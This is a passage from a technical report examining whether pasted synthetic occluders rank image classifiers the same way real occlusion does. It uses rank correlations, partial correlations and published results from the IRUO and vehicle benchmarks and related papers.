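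These choices can have large effects. On the vehicles, the choice of layer changed accuracy under heavy cut-outs by 15 points. Dropping the two training terms lowered the ResNeXt version's average from 94.1% to 84.4%, barely above plain ResNeXt. Even an ordinary network's accuracy can vary between implementations. Under heavy cut-outs, *TDAPNet* reports 52.2% for VGG, while Kortylewski and colleagues report 62.2%.

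Two checks would help decide between these explanations. Running the IRUO version on the vehicle pictures would show whether it reproduces the published accuracy of over 90%. If it does, comparing its results on IRUO's airplanes and animals would show whether flexible bodies are the problem.

Whatever the cause, the conflict matters to anyone using a published ranking. For the conservation group, testing on animals mattered more than using real occlusion. The vehicle results, even those with real occluders, would have badly misled the group because they favour a model that did poorly on animals. Pasting boxes onto its own animal photographs would probably have shown the group that this model was a poor choice.

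## Whether synthetic occlusion tells more than accuracy on clear images

The conservation group would not have needed to paste anything to rule out CompositionalNet, which already came last on IRUO's clear pictures. The group already has its accuracies on clear pictures, so pasted occluders have to improve on the ranking these give. On IRUO they hardly do. On the vehicle benchmark they usually do, because some of its models give up accuracy on clear pictures in exchange for resistance to occlusion. (The rank correlations for both benchmarks are again calculations from the published tables.)

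### The clear ranking on IRUO

At level 1, where up to half of the object is hidden, Spearman's rho between the ranking on clear images and the ranking under real occlusion is 0.98. The best pasted occluder, white boxes, reaches 0.88. At level 2, the clear ranking reaches 0.93, and only black boxes do better, at 0.95. Without ViT, whose scores under pasted occluders are suspicious, white and black boxes rise to 0.96 at level 1, while the clear ranking stays at 0.98.

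Comparing the models in pairs gives the same result. At level 1, the clear ranking reverses three of the 91 pairs, and the models in those pairs are at most 0.3 points apart under real occlusion. White boxes reverse eleven pairs, including the same three. At level 2, the clear ranking reverses seven pairs, none more than 1.3 points apart. White boxes correct five of those seven but reverse seven others, partly because they place plain Swin, the second-best model under real occlusion, below all three versions of DeiT. Swin with Mixup ranks first both on clear images and under real occlusion at either level.

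The ranking on clear images predicts the ranking under real occlusion so well because the models lose similar amounts of accuracy, which leaves their order mostly unchanged. Their accuracies on clear images range from 66.7% to 89.4%, while their losses under real occlusion range only from 13.3 to 15.9 points at level 1 and from 28.8 to 34.6 points at level 2.

Kassaw and colleagues write that none of their models has an advantage specific to occlusion, so a developer can improve accuracy under occlusion by improving accuracy on clear pictures. They add that the pattern may not hold generally. They do not mention that if clear pictures already rank the models in the same order as real occlusion, a pasted-occlusion test that gives a similar order saves no work.

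The models' accuracy losses may be more similar because of how they were trained. Each model's settings were chosen by searching for the highest overall accuracy on IRUO, and such a search is unlikely to keep a setting that loses three points on clear pictures to gain two under occlusion. The clear and really occluded pictures also come from the same videos, which probably inflates the 0.98, though the pasted pictures have the same advantage because they were made from those clear pictures.

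### Models that trade clear accuracy for resistance

On the vehicle benchmark, ranking classifiers by their accuracy on clear images poorly predicts their ranking under real occlusion. The clear images can be either the PASCAL3D+ photographs before occluders were pasted onto them or the clear COCO photographs, which come from the same source as the really occluded ones.

| Share of vehicle hidden | Clear PASCAL3D+ | Clear COCO | Pasted occluders |
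|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| 40–60% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| 60–80% | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.50 to 0.85 |

The PASCAL3D+ column is the fairer baseline because the occluders were pasted onto those same photographs. Pasted occluders of every kind beat it at every level. They also beat clear COCO pictures, except at the light level, where cut-outs still do better but all three kinds of box do worse. Someone who already has clear pictures from the place where the classifier will work may therefore gain nothing by pasting boxes onto pictures from elsewhere.

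Real occlusion lowers some models' accuracy much more than others'. VGG-16 loses 37.5 points between clear COCO pictures and heavy real occlusion, while CoD, the older compositional model, loses only 15.1. CoD is 6 points behind VGG-16 on clear pictures and 16.4 points ahead when 60–80% of the vehicle is hidden. CompNet-p4 shows a milder version of the same pattern, ranking sixth of the seven models on clear COCO pictures but second at the light and middle levels of real occlusion. Without CoD and CompNet-p4, rho between clear COCO pictures and real occlusion rises to 0.97, 0.82 and 0.97 at the three levels. Five models are very few, and the two to drop were chosen after the results were known, but the change is large enough to show that most of the disagreement comes from those two.

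Clear vehicles are also so easy to classify that most of the models get similar scores, which makes accuracy on them a poor basis for comparison. Six of the seven models score between 96.6% and 98.5% on the clear COCO pictures, and three tie at 99.3% on PASCAL3D+.

One unusual model can spoil the ranking by accuracy on clear images. In an invented example, A, B and C are ordinary networks, and D is built to ignore occluders.

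| Model | Clear | Pasted | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 66% |
| B | 86% | 71% | 62% |
| C | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| D | 80% | 77% | 70% |

With only A, B and C, the clear ranking matches the real one, so the pasted test adds no information about the ranking. Adding D lowers rho between clear and real from 1 to −0.2, because D is last on clear pictures and first under real occlusion. A buyer who went by clear accuracy would install A, which scores 4 points lower than D under real occlusion. The pasted ranking still matches the real one with D included.

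Training, like design, can change accuracy under occlusion much more than accuracy on clear pictures. Kortylewski and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on COCO vehicles with all four kinds of occluder pasted over them, a method they call CutPaste. VGG-16's accuracy on clear pictures was 99.3%, barely higher than the 99.1% it reached when trained on clear COCO vehicles alone. Under real occlusion, its accuracy rose from 78.8% to 89.9% at the middle level and from 63.0% to 80.8% at the heavy level, where it classified 13 more of the 73 pictures correctly. For TDAPNet, the same training lowered clear accuracy from 99.4% to 98.1% but raised accuracy under heavy real occlusion from 69.9% to 79.5%. A developer who tested only on clear pictures would have seen no reason to use CutPaste on VGG-16 and a reason to avoid it on TDAPNet.

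### The accuracy line

Parallel loss is one case of a wider pattern. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models trained for ImageNet. They plotted each model's accuracy on the usual test pictures against its accuracy on pictures that differ in some way. One set of such pictures was ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by closely following the original procedure. All the models did worse on ImageNetV2, but the 78 ordinary ones lay almost exactly on a line, with an r² of 1.00 to two decimals. An r² of 1 means that accuracy on the old pictures fully predicts accuracy on the new ones. For two other new test sets r² was 0.95, and for a fourth it was 0.83.

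If every model lay exactly on a rising line, the two rankings would be identical. The clear ranking can go wrong only where models depart from the line, so a second test is useful for ranking only if it detects those departures. Taori and colleagues call a departure effective robustness:

$$e(f) = a_{shift}(f) - \beta(a_{clear}(f))$$

Here a_clear and a_shift are model f's accuracies on the familiar and the changed pictures. The line fitted to ordinary models, β, predicts a model's accuracy on the changed pictures from its accuracy on the familiar ones. In the invented example, A, B and C all lose 24 points under real occlusion, so the line predicts 56% for D. D scores 70%, which gives it an effective robustness of 14 points.

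*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 trained models and several other kinds of image. The line was straighter with both accuracies on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to achieve.

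One of their datasets, which is close to the conservation group's problem, contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and its changed test set comes from cameras in new locations. R² was 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained only on the wildlife pictures, and the two groups followed different lines. If the candidates had different pretraining, one with lower accuracy on clear images may therefore do better in a new forest.

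#### Why a line appears and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The change multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

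$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{shift}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{clear})$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit conversion. The slope depends only on the change, so all such classifiers lie near the same line, and they lie closer to it the more dimensions there are.

The proof requires the random shift to be independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that pretraining on other data can break this condition if those data contain information about the shift, and can put a model above the line. The same reasoning plausibly applies to CompositionalNets and CutPaste, whose designers knew that something would cover the object. Most of the IRUO models were designed without such knowledge.

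The line also fails for some changes unrelated to a model's design. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. When random noise was added to small photographs, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs. How a researcher alters pictures can therefore determine whether accuracy on clear images predicts accuracy on the altered ones, and there is no reason to assume that a box of noise and a branch are alike in this respect.

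#### Whether it holds for newer models

More recent work shows that the relationship between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on changed ones can reverse, which is a reason to check it before relying on it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examined a satellite-image dataset with wrong labels in the training data. When models learned those labels completely, higher accuracy on familiar images went with lower accuracy on changed ones. The usual relationship returned when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

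*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with gradually increasing changes of weather or style. The ranking of the models depended on both the kind of change and its severity. A single ranking from clear images can't match all of these rankings, so it must contain errors for some of the changes, though how large they are depends on how close the models' accuracies were to begin with.

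The best models have also improved greatly under artificial distortion. *LAION-C* (2025) found that vision models typically scored higher than people on its distortions involving occlusion, while older designs such as ResNet still scored far below people on some of its most complex distortions. Neither benchmark uses real occluders. It is still unknown whether the models of 2026 lose accuracy as evenly as the fourteen tested on IRUO.

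### A test of added value

Whether pasted occluders add anything to clear accuracy depends on whether they show the same departures from the line as real ones do. A researcher can measure this as follows:

1. Measure every model's accuracy on clear pictures, with pasted occluders and under real occlusion.
2. Fit one line that predicts real accuracy from clear accuracy and another that predicts pasted accuracy from clear accuracy.
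3. Calculate how far each model lies above or below each line.
4. Correlate the two sets of departures.

In the invented example, D lies 14 points above the line for real occlusion and 12 above the line for pasted occlusion. Suppose the group also considers E, an ordinary network trained on pictures with boxes over them, which scores 84% on clear pictures, 79% on pasted ones and 60% under real occlusion. E lies 10 points above the pasted line but on the real one, and it ranks first of the five on the pasted test but fourth under real occlusion. A high correlation between models' departures from the two lines would mean that models like D are common and models like E are rare.

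Taori and colleagues ran a similar test without occlusion. For models with special training or unusually large training sets, they compared departures from the line under artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur, with departures on ImageNetV2. The correlation was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to fool a model, it was −0.05. They caution that these are averages over many corruptions, and that some individual corruptions predicted natural changes much better than others. The result shows that a synthetic test can fail to add anything, but not that pasted occluders fail, since neither side of the comparison hid part of an object.

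#### Results for IRUO

The same calculation works on ranks, using the three correlations between the real (r), pasted (p) and clear (c) rankings:

$$\rho_{rp\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{rp} - \rho_{rc}\,\rho_{pc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{rc}^2)(1-\rho_{pc}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation measures the agreement between real and pasted ranks that remains after removing what both share with the clear ranks. At level 1, the clear ranks have a rho of 0.90 with the white-box ranks and 0.98 with the real-occlusion ranks. The product is 0.88, the same as the rho between white boxes and real occlusion. The partial correlation is therefore close to zero, and their shared link with clear accuracy accounts for all of the agreement.

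| Pasted occluder | Level 1 | Level 1 without ViT | Level 2 | Level 2 without ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White boxes | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Black boxes | −0.09 | −0.21 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Noise boxes | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Zebra-print boxes | −0.28 | −0.36 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Cut-out objects | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

At level 1, none of the pasted occluders adds anything to accuracy on clear images. This is weak evidence against them, because the models' losses under real occlusion, apart from CompositionalNet's, lie within 1.3 points of each other. Differences that small could come from which videos happened to be in the test set, in which case no proxy could predict them.

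The values at level 2 look much better, but ViT accounts for a good part of them. It ranks eighth on clear images but eleventh under real occlusion, and it falls further under pasted occluders. Without ViT, four of the five values are still positive. But with thirteen independent models, chance alone would produce a value above about 0.58 or below about −0.58 one time in twenty, and the true threshold is higher because many of IRUO's models are closely related. Black boxes may add a little information when more than half of the object is hidden, but testing this would take more models.

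#### Results for vehicles

On the vehicle benchmark, with clear PASCAL3D+ images as the baseline, all twelve partial correlations are positive. They range from 0.29 to 0.79 at the light level, from 0.87 to 0.88 at the middle level and from 0.59 to 0.87 at the heavy level. With seven models, the chance threshold is about 0.81. The correlations exceed it for all four occluders at the middle level and for the three kinds of box at the heavy level. All twelve values come from the same seven models, so they are not separate confirmations.

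A ranking on pasted occluders is therefore more informative than unoccluded accuracy on one benchmark but not on the other, and both results depend heavily on which models were tested. Hardly any of the models on IRUO depart from the line under real occlusion, so a pasted test has little to detect. Most of the models on the vehicle benchmark were designed to depart from it. The conservation group's six candidates could resemble either set. If they are all ordinary networks with the same pretraining, the clear-image accuracies the group already has are probably as good a guide as a test with pasted boxes. If one of them was built or trained for occlusion, its accuracy on clear images may not reflect its main advantage.

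A better test would train each of several ordinary networks twice, once on clear pictures and once with a method such as CutPaste, then compare all of them on clear, pasted and really occluded pictures of the same classes. The pasted test should use occluders absent from training. Otherwise models like E would score well only because they had been trained on the same boxes.

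## What a pasted occluder changes besides hiding the object

Training on pasted boxes can raise a model's score on a pasted test without helping it recognise objects behind real branches. A pasted test can also favour the wrong model because pasted boxes differ from real occluders in other ways. A pasted box adds its own edges and patterns. It usually covers one solid area of the object, where leaves or a fence would leave gaps, and the rest of the background stays unchanged. If any of these differences affects some models more than others, real and pasted rankings that agree for the models tested may not agree for new models, training methods or occluders.

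Published results clearly show that the pattern on a box can change the ranking of models, and they suggest that similarity to the training images can too. The evidence on gaps and background concerns accuracy and doesn't show that either changes the ranking.

### Edges, colour and texture

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, imagine two classifiers that tell cats from trucks. One recognises a cat only by its pointed ears, while the other uses the whole animal. If a large rectangle covers the ears, the first classifier fails. The second still has the rest of the cat to use, but it may answer "truck" because the rectangle's straight edges look like part of one. If it does, both classifiers get the same low score, although the second would probably do better on a cat partly hidden by a bush.

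Pasting a patch over a picture can bias a network towards a particular wrong class. In *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion*, Marcu (2022) pasted rectangles over pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, and counted how many more wrong predictions each class received. Ordinary networks and networks trained with Mixup tended to misclassify the covered pictures as trucks. When Marcu and Prügel-Bennett removed the trucks and trained new networks on the other nine classes, the networks mistook covered pictures for boats instead. The effect varies with the data. On small pictures of clothing, black patches caused a visible bias towards one class only in the Mixup networks.

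Marcu and Prügel-Bennett measure the bias with a data interference index. For each class c and each training run r, they calculate how much the share of wrong answers naming that class rises when the pictures are altered, and scale it by the number of classes. They ignore classes whose share falls. The index is then

$$DI = \operatorname{mean}_r\!\left(\frac{c_{max}^{\,r}}{\sum_c c^{\,r}}\right)\times \operatorname{mean}_r\!\left(c_{max}^{\,r}\right)$$

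where c_max is the rise for the class that gains most on average over five runs. The index is high when the alteration causes many extra errors and most of them name the same class. For comparison, random noise gives an ordinary CIFAR-10 network an index of only 0.09.

#### iOcclusion

To remove this bias from comparisons, both papers propose a measure called iOcclusion. It compares the gap between training and test accuracy before and after covering p% of each picture:

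$$iOcclusion_p = \left|\frac{A(D^p_{train}) - A(D^p_{test})}{A(D_{train}) - A(D_{test})}\right|$$

A is accuracy and D^p is a set of pictures with p% of the pixels covered. Suppose a model scores 100% on its training pictures and 94% on new ones. With 30% of each picture covered, it scores 90% and 81%. The gap grows from 6 points to 9, so iOcclusion is 9/6, or 1.5. If the covered scores were 50% and 48.8% instead, the gap would shrink to 1.2 points and iOcclusion would be 1.2/6, or 0.2. The reasoning is that a robust model still recognises its training pictures when they are covered, which keeps the gap open, while a fragile model falls towards guessing on both sets.

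Marcu and Prügel-Bennett then built a network that should cope well with missing parts but still react to straight edges. They modified FMix, an augmentation that replaces an irregularly shaped part of one picture with part of another. FMix normally draws new shapes throughout training, but they used only three shapes, fixed at the start. The table compares the networks on CIFAR-10, with patches from other photographs covering 30% of each picture.

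| Training | Interference index | Accuracy | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 1.67 | 48.0% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.98 | 58.7% | 0.57 |
| Three fixed shapes | 0.39 | 60.8% | 1.20 |
| CutMix | 0.14 | 76.6% | 1.09 |
| FMix | 0.15 | 78.0% | 1.46 |

The network trained on three fixed shapes is close to Mixup in accuracy and almost 16 points behind CutMix. On iOcclusion, it is slightly ahead of CutMix, but by less than the variation between training runs. Marcu reports a clearer reversal in a similar experiment, where CutMix leads on accuracy (82.4% to 66.4%) but trails on iOcclusion (1.16 to 1.45). In both experiments, only this pair of models changes order.

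The interference index shows that rectangular patches can distort a comparison, but iOcclusion isn't a good replacement for someone choosing a classifier. If the model in the worked example had scored only 72% on covered new pictures, the gap would be 18 points and iOcclusion would rise from 1.5 to 3.0, so the lower accuracy would make the model look twice as robust. Marcu also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with randomly assigned labels, so none could classify new pictures better than chance. The ones trained with FMix still scored as more robust on iOcclusion. Marcu presents this as an advantage because the measure detects a difference that accuracy misses, but none of these networks would be useful to the conservation group.

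Neither paper compares the measures with results on naturally occluded photographs, so it is unknown which gives a ranking closer to the one under real occlusion. Real occluders also add content to the image. If leaves make a classifier answer "frog", they will do so in the forest too, and a test that removed this effect would be less realistic. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett partly accept this point, recommending iOcclusion when little is known about the occluders but saying that testing with the actual occluders could be safer when there are only a few.

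#### Grey patches and foliage

A plain patch can also add too little visual detail to stand in for a real occluder. Gijzen and colleagues found that their car classifier lost more accuracy to vegetation and rubble than to smoke or grey patches. They used the same kind of irregular mask for each, so the shapes stayed comparable while the appearance changed. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network suggest why. With grey patches, the network still relied mainly on the visible parts of the car, but with vegetation and rubble, the most influential regions were often on the occluder.

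This experiment shows a loss of accuracy, but it can't show whether the ranking of classifiers would change, because it used a single network design on one collection of cars. Still, a test with grey patches could easily undervalue the system that Gijzen and colleagues built in response. Their system locates the occluder, paints it grey, and passes the picture to a version of the classifier trained for that amount of occlusion. Averaged over all amounts of occlusion, it scored 18.5 points higher than a classifier trained on pictures with vegetation over them. Painting a grey patch grey changes nothing, so a test with grey patches would show almost none of the painting step's benefit.

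Plain boxes may have the opposite effect on the CompositionalNets tested on vehicles, because Kortylewski and colleagues found that these networks locate white and noise boxes more easily than textured boxes or cut-out objects.

#### Zebra print

IRUO provides direct evidence that the pattern on a box can change the order of models. The black and zebra-print boxes follow the same rules for size and position, so their appearance is the main difference between them. These are the accuracies of six of the fourteen models when more than half of the object is hidden:

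| Model | Real occlusion | Black boxes | Zebra-print boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 59.4% | 78.5% | 76.2% |
| DeiT | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% |
| ResNeXt | 49.6% | 57.4% | 26.7% |
| ResNeXt + CutMix | 48.0% | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 54.0% | 40.5% |
| VGG-16 | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.1% |

These six classifiers rank in the same order under black boxes as under real occlusion. Zebra print moves ResNeXt from third to last and DeiT from second to fifth, while Swin's accuracy is only 2.3 points lower than with black boxes. A developer who tested only with zebra print would conclude that CutMix improves ResNeXt's accuracy by 21.7 points, although CutMix lowers it by 1.6 points under real occlusion.

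One likely reason is that zebra is one of IRUO's 23 classes, so a network that relies on texture may well answer "zebra" when zebra stripes fill much of the picture. Kassaw and colleagues do not discuss this or report which wrong answers the models gave, but anyone with the published models could count them. If most of the extra errors are "zebra", the low correlation for textured boxes comes largely from the choice of zebra stripes, and a texture unrelated to the classes might give a much higher correlation.

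### Occluders that resemble the training pictures

CutMix pastes a rectangle of random size from one training picture over another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. If a piece of a bus fills 30% of a cat picture, the label becomes 70% cat and 30% bus. Training therefore includes many objects partly covered by pieces of other photographs. Pictures with pasted cut-outs closely resemble these training pictures, although the cut-outs follow the outline of an object and the label names only the target.

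If this likeness helps, CutMix should improve accuracy more under cut-outs than under real occlusion. On IRUO, with more than half of the object hidden, it does:

| Network | Cut-outs: plain | Cut-outs: CutMix | Real: plain | Real: CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 51.0% | 54.5% | 49.6% | 48.0% |
| DeiT | 73.1% | 74.0% | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| Swin | 69.8% | 72.6% | 59.4% | 58.1% |

For all three networks, the CutMix version scores higher on the cut-out test, but the plain version scores higher under real occlusion. A developer who relied on the cut-outs would therefore choose the wrong version each time and lose 0.7 to 1.6 points of accuracy under real occlusion.

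The pattern is consistent, but the gaps under real occlusion are small enough to be due to chance. In the filtered set of 184 heavily occluded pictures that Kassaw and colleagues prepared for volunteers, the CutMix versions of DeiT and Swin each classify two more pictures correctly than the plain versions. Only the CutMix version of ResNeXt still trails its plain version, by seven pictures.

Two other results from IRUO complicate the explanation. Mixup also beats the plain version of all three networks under heavy cut-outs, by 1.3 points for ResNeXt, 0.5 for DeiT and 3.3 for Swin, even though it blends whole pictures without covering anything. The advantage may therefore come from learning to tolerate parts of a second photograph in general. CutMix has no consistent advantage with boxes at the same occlusion level. For example, it helps DeiT with black boxes but hurts ResNeXt and Swin.

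Deep Feature Augmentation's extra training used objects cut out of COCO photographs, as the cut-out test does, yet it scored 48.2% under heavy cut-outs, compared with 51.0% for plain ResNeXt. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that the method may have done better in its original paper because that paper used the same synthetic occluders for training and testing. If so, resemblance between training and test occluders helps only when it is quite close.

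#### CutPaste on real vehicles

Training on pasted occluders can help models with real occluders as well as pasted ones, so people will want to use and rank models trained this way. Researchers therefore can't simply leave these models out of the ranking, even though pasted tests resemble their training images. Kortylewski and colleagues trained five networks on unoccluded COCO vehicles, then again with either Cutout, using 70-by-70-pixel squares, or CutPaste, which adds their four kinds of pasted occluder. The table gives average accuracy on real COCO vehicles, weighting unoccluded images and the three levels of real occlusion equally.

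| Network | Clear training | Cutout | CutPaste |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.4% | 88.3% | 90.6% |
| TDAPNet | 86.5% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| CompNet-p4 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 91.4% |
| CompNet-p5 | 90.3% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| CompNet-Multi | 93.0% | 92.9% | 94.4% |

Without augmentation, VGG-16 is 4.1 points behind TDAPNet, the network that masks out occluded features, but it overtakes TDAPNet with either augmentation. With CutPaste, most of VGG-16's lead comes from lightly occluded vehicles, where it is 3.1 points ahead. TDAPNet is still 0.6 points ahead at the middle occlusion level, and VGG-16 leads by one image at the heavy level.

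The accuracies in the table come from real vehicles, so pasted test images didn't cause the reversal. A ranking of network designs can therefore change when their training changes, even if the occluders stay the same. This limits how far the IRUO result applies, because Kassaw and colleagues trained almost all their models on clear pictures only. They cite two works for that choice, and in one of them, by Kortylewski and colleagues, CutPaste raised the average accuracy of all five networks.

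A test with pasted occluders is hardest to trust when only some of the classifiers have trained on those occluders. *LAION-C* includes an extreme case, a "stickers" distortion that covers a picture with patches of other images. A large vision transformer scored 24.6% on these pictures. After training on 336,000 pictures with the benchmark's six distortions, it scored 67.4%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The researchers ran this experiment to show that the task was solvable, and they warn against using the distortions for ordinary training. They suspect that the retrained network relies on cues that people would not use. If so, its accuracy might improve much less on pictures with real occluders, but they did not test this.

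Leaving pictures with pasted occluders out of a model's final training doesn't fully solve the problem. *LAION-C* shows that a large collection of web pictures already contains many of the distortions, such as blur and noise, that older benchmarks used as unfamiliar test cases. The same may be true of black boxes, since people often use them to cover faces and number plates. A developer comparing two current models with different training data may be unable to tell which was trained on more black boxes.

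#### Natural and artificial occluders in training

Training with more natural occluders may give a network different strengths from training with plain shapes. Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition*, trained three networks of the same design: one on ordinary ImageNet pictures, one on pictures partly covered by computer-generated shapes of a single colour, and one on pictures partly covered by objects cut out of photographs. Both kinds of occluder are synthetic by the definition used here. They tested the networks with nine types of occluder, including mud splashes, bars and polka dots, at six levels of visibility.

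Training with either cut-out objects or plain shapes as occluders raised the networks' accuracy and made their errors on individual pictures more like human errors. The pattern of which occluders were hard or easy became more human-like with cut-outs but less human-like with plain shapes. Replacing the cut-outs' natural texture with one colour removed part of the improvement, so both outline and texture seem to matter.

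The training occluder therefore affects which kinds of occluder lower a network's accuracy most. If two networks are weak on different kinds, the choice of test occluder can decide which one scores higher. The published conference abstract gives no accuracies for individual occluders, so it doesn't show whether the networks' ranking changed with the occluder.

### Gaps, lines and small squares

A box hides one solid region of an object, but a fence or a leafy branch leaves many small gaps. Kassaw and colleagues call this property diffuseness and define it as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluders. If each pixel has four neighbours, a solid square 100 pixels wide has a diffuseness of 0.01, because only the pixels at its edge have non-occluding neighbours. A chessboard of single pixels has a diffuseness of 1, because every neighbour of an occluding pixel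 shows the object.

Two experiments on a further set of pictures, IRUO-Diffuse, compared Swin with people. The first hid up to 90% of the object with solid grey boxes, grids of horizontal and vertical lines, or slanted lines. At the higher levels of occlusion, Swin did about as well as people with solid boxes but worse than people with both kinds of line. At the highest level, the difference between boxes and lines was about 9 points. The second experiment hid 25%, 50% or 75% of the picture with regular patterns of squares 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide. Squares 4 pixels wide or smaller lowered Swin's accuracy more than people's, while with 16-pixel squares the two were nearly level.

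These comparisons use little human data. Five volunteers gave a total of 250 answers in each experiment. If the answers in the first experiment were spread evenly over three kinds of occluder and four levels of occlusion, each combination had about 21, and the standard error at 75% accuracy would be about 9 percentage points. The general trend is therefore better evidence than any single difference in accuracy.

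Kassaw and colleagues suggest that the size of a transformer's patches may explain the trend. Swin first cuts the picture into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. If an occluder covers some patches completely and leaves others untouched, the network can give little weight to the covered ones. If every patch contains a mixture of object and occluder, the network has no clean patches to use. The table shows this effect for a chessboard pattern that hides half of the picture. The diffuseness values and shares of clean patches were calculated for this report, and the last column assumes that the pattern is offset from the patches by two pixels in both directions.

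| Width of squares | Diffuseness | Clean patches, aligned | Clean patches, two pixels out of line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 pixels | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 0.25 | 50% | 0% |
| 8 pixels | 0.13 | 50% | 13% |
| 16 pixels | 0.06 | 50% | 28% |

With perfect alignment, 4-pixel squares should be as easy for Swin as 16-pixel ones. The published results group them with the smaller squares, which fits the explanation only if the pattern and the patches were misaligned. Resizing the images could cause that misalignment. Attention maps from ViT, which has larger patches, also fit the explanation. Attention to the visible parts of the object is high when the occluding squares are large and much lower when they are smaller than a patch.

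If the explanation is correct, diffuse occluders could change how transformers rank. DeiT usually uses patches 16 pixels wide, so the gaps between leaves might be big enough to keep some of Swin's smaller patches clean but none of DeiT's. This would fit the IRUO result that DeiT models rank first under heavy noise boxes and cut-outs, while Swin models rank first under heavy real occlusion. But Swin and DeiT differ in many other ways, and nobody has sorted the real pictures by how diffuse their occluders are.

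IRUO-Diffuse suggests that solid boxes are a poor substitute for leaves and fences, but it can't show whether diffuse occlusion changes the ranking of models, because its published comparison includes only Swin and people. The paper's abstract claims that diffuse occlusion is especially hard for convolutional networks, but the comparison doesn't include any. If the claim is right, fences would widen Swin's lead over convolutional networks without changing their order. The patterns are also synthetic. Kassaw and colleagues justify using them by citing their earlier conclusion that synthetic occlusion ranks models much as real occlusion does, so the experiment can't also serve as evidence for that conclusion.

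### Background, crowding and occluders of the same class

A box pasted over a fish usually leaves most of the water visible. A model that has learned to associate water with fish can still classify the image correctly, even if little of the fish is visible. Using the background this way is often harder with real occluders, because other objects take up part of the background and IRUO crops the picture around the visible part of the target.

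The best models in *LAION-C* probably use such cues. On the stickers distortion, the best model scored far higher than the best of 19 human participants. The researchers conclude that current models combine many kinds of information, "in all likelihood" including background pixels. The models also made mistakes on different pictures from people. Agreement between their mistakes ranged from about 0 to 0.4, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical mistakes. However, these results don't isolate the effect of the background, and the benchmark has no real occlusion to show whether the models would rank the same way.

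Results on IRUO hint that intact surroundings might help some models more than others. When white boxes hide more than half of the object, Swin scores 12.8 points higher than under real occlusion and DeiT 15.4 points higher, compared with only 5.1 for ResNeXt and 3.5 for ResNet-50. Transformers can relate distant parts of a picture directly, so they may be better at using what surrounds the box. They might equally benefit more from the sharper and larger objects in the clear pictures. Either way, the transformers were already ahead of the convolutional networks, so the extra points exaggerate their lead without changing which family ranks higher.

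A simple control would be to cover each object completely and test the models on what is left. Any accuracy above guessing would have to come from the background or the outline of the covered area. Models that do well on this control are the most likely to rank too high on a test with pasted occluders.

Unlike a real occluder, a box or cut-out pasted from another photograph is not in the same light as the object and cannot cast a shadow on it. This might make pasted occluders easier to separate from the object, but the IRUO results do not show how much the differences matter.

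#### When another animal is in front

When one animal partly hides another in a crowded scene, a classifier that names the animal in front is right only if both belong to the same class. Covering the target with a grey box doesn't test how often this happens or whether the answer is right, because there is no second animal to name.

To guard against confusion about which object was the target, Kassaw and colleagues put a cross at the centre of each picture they showed volunteers and asked them to click on the object they were naming. A classifier receives only the crop, so it has to rely on the target usually being near the centre.

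This could change the ranking of two hypothetical classifiers if F tends to name whichever animal is most visible and G relies mainly on the centre of the crop.

| What hides the target | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| An animal of the same class | 90% | 70% |
| An animal of another class | 10% | 60% |
| A pasted grey box | 80% | 70% |

F leads by 10 points on the pasted test. It also leads in real scenes, 82% to 69%, when 90% of the occluding animals belong to the target's class. When only half do, G leads 65% to 50%. The order changes when the same-class share falls below about 71%. The pasted test could therefore rank the two classifiers correctly for a group that photographs herds of deer but incorrectly for one that photographs mixed species at a waterhole.

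IRUO has no labels for checking this. Kassaw and colleagues mention HOOT, a dataset for tracking occluded objects in video, whose labels distinguish occluders of the same class as the object from other occluders. But HOOT divides the amount of occlusion less finely than IRUO, so they don't consider it a full replacement.

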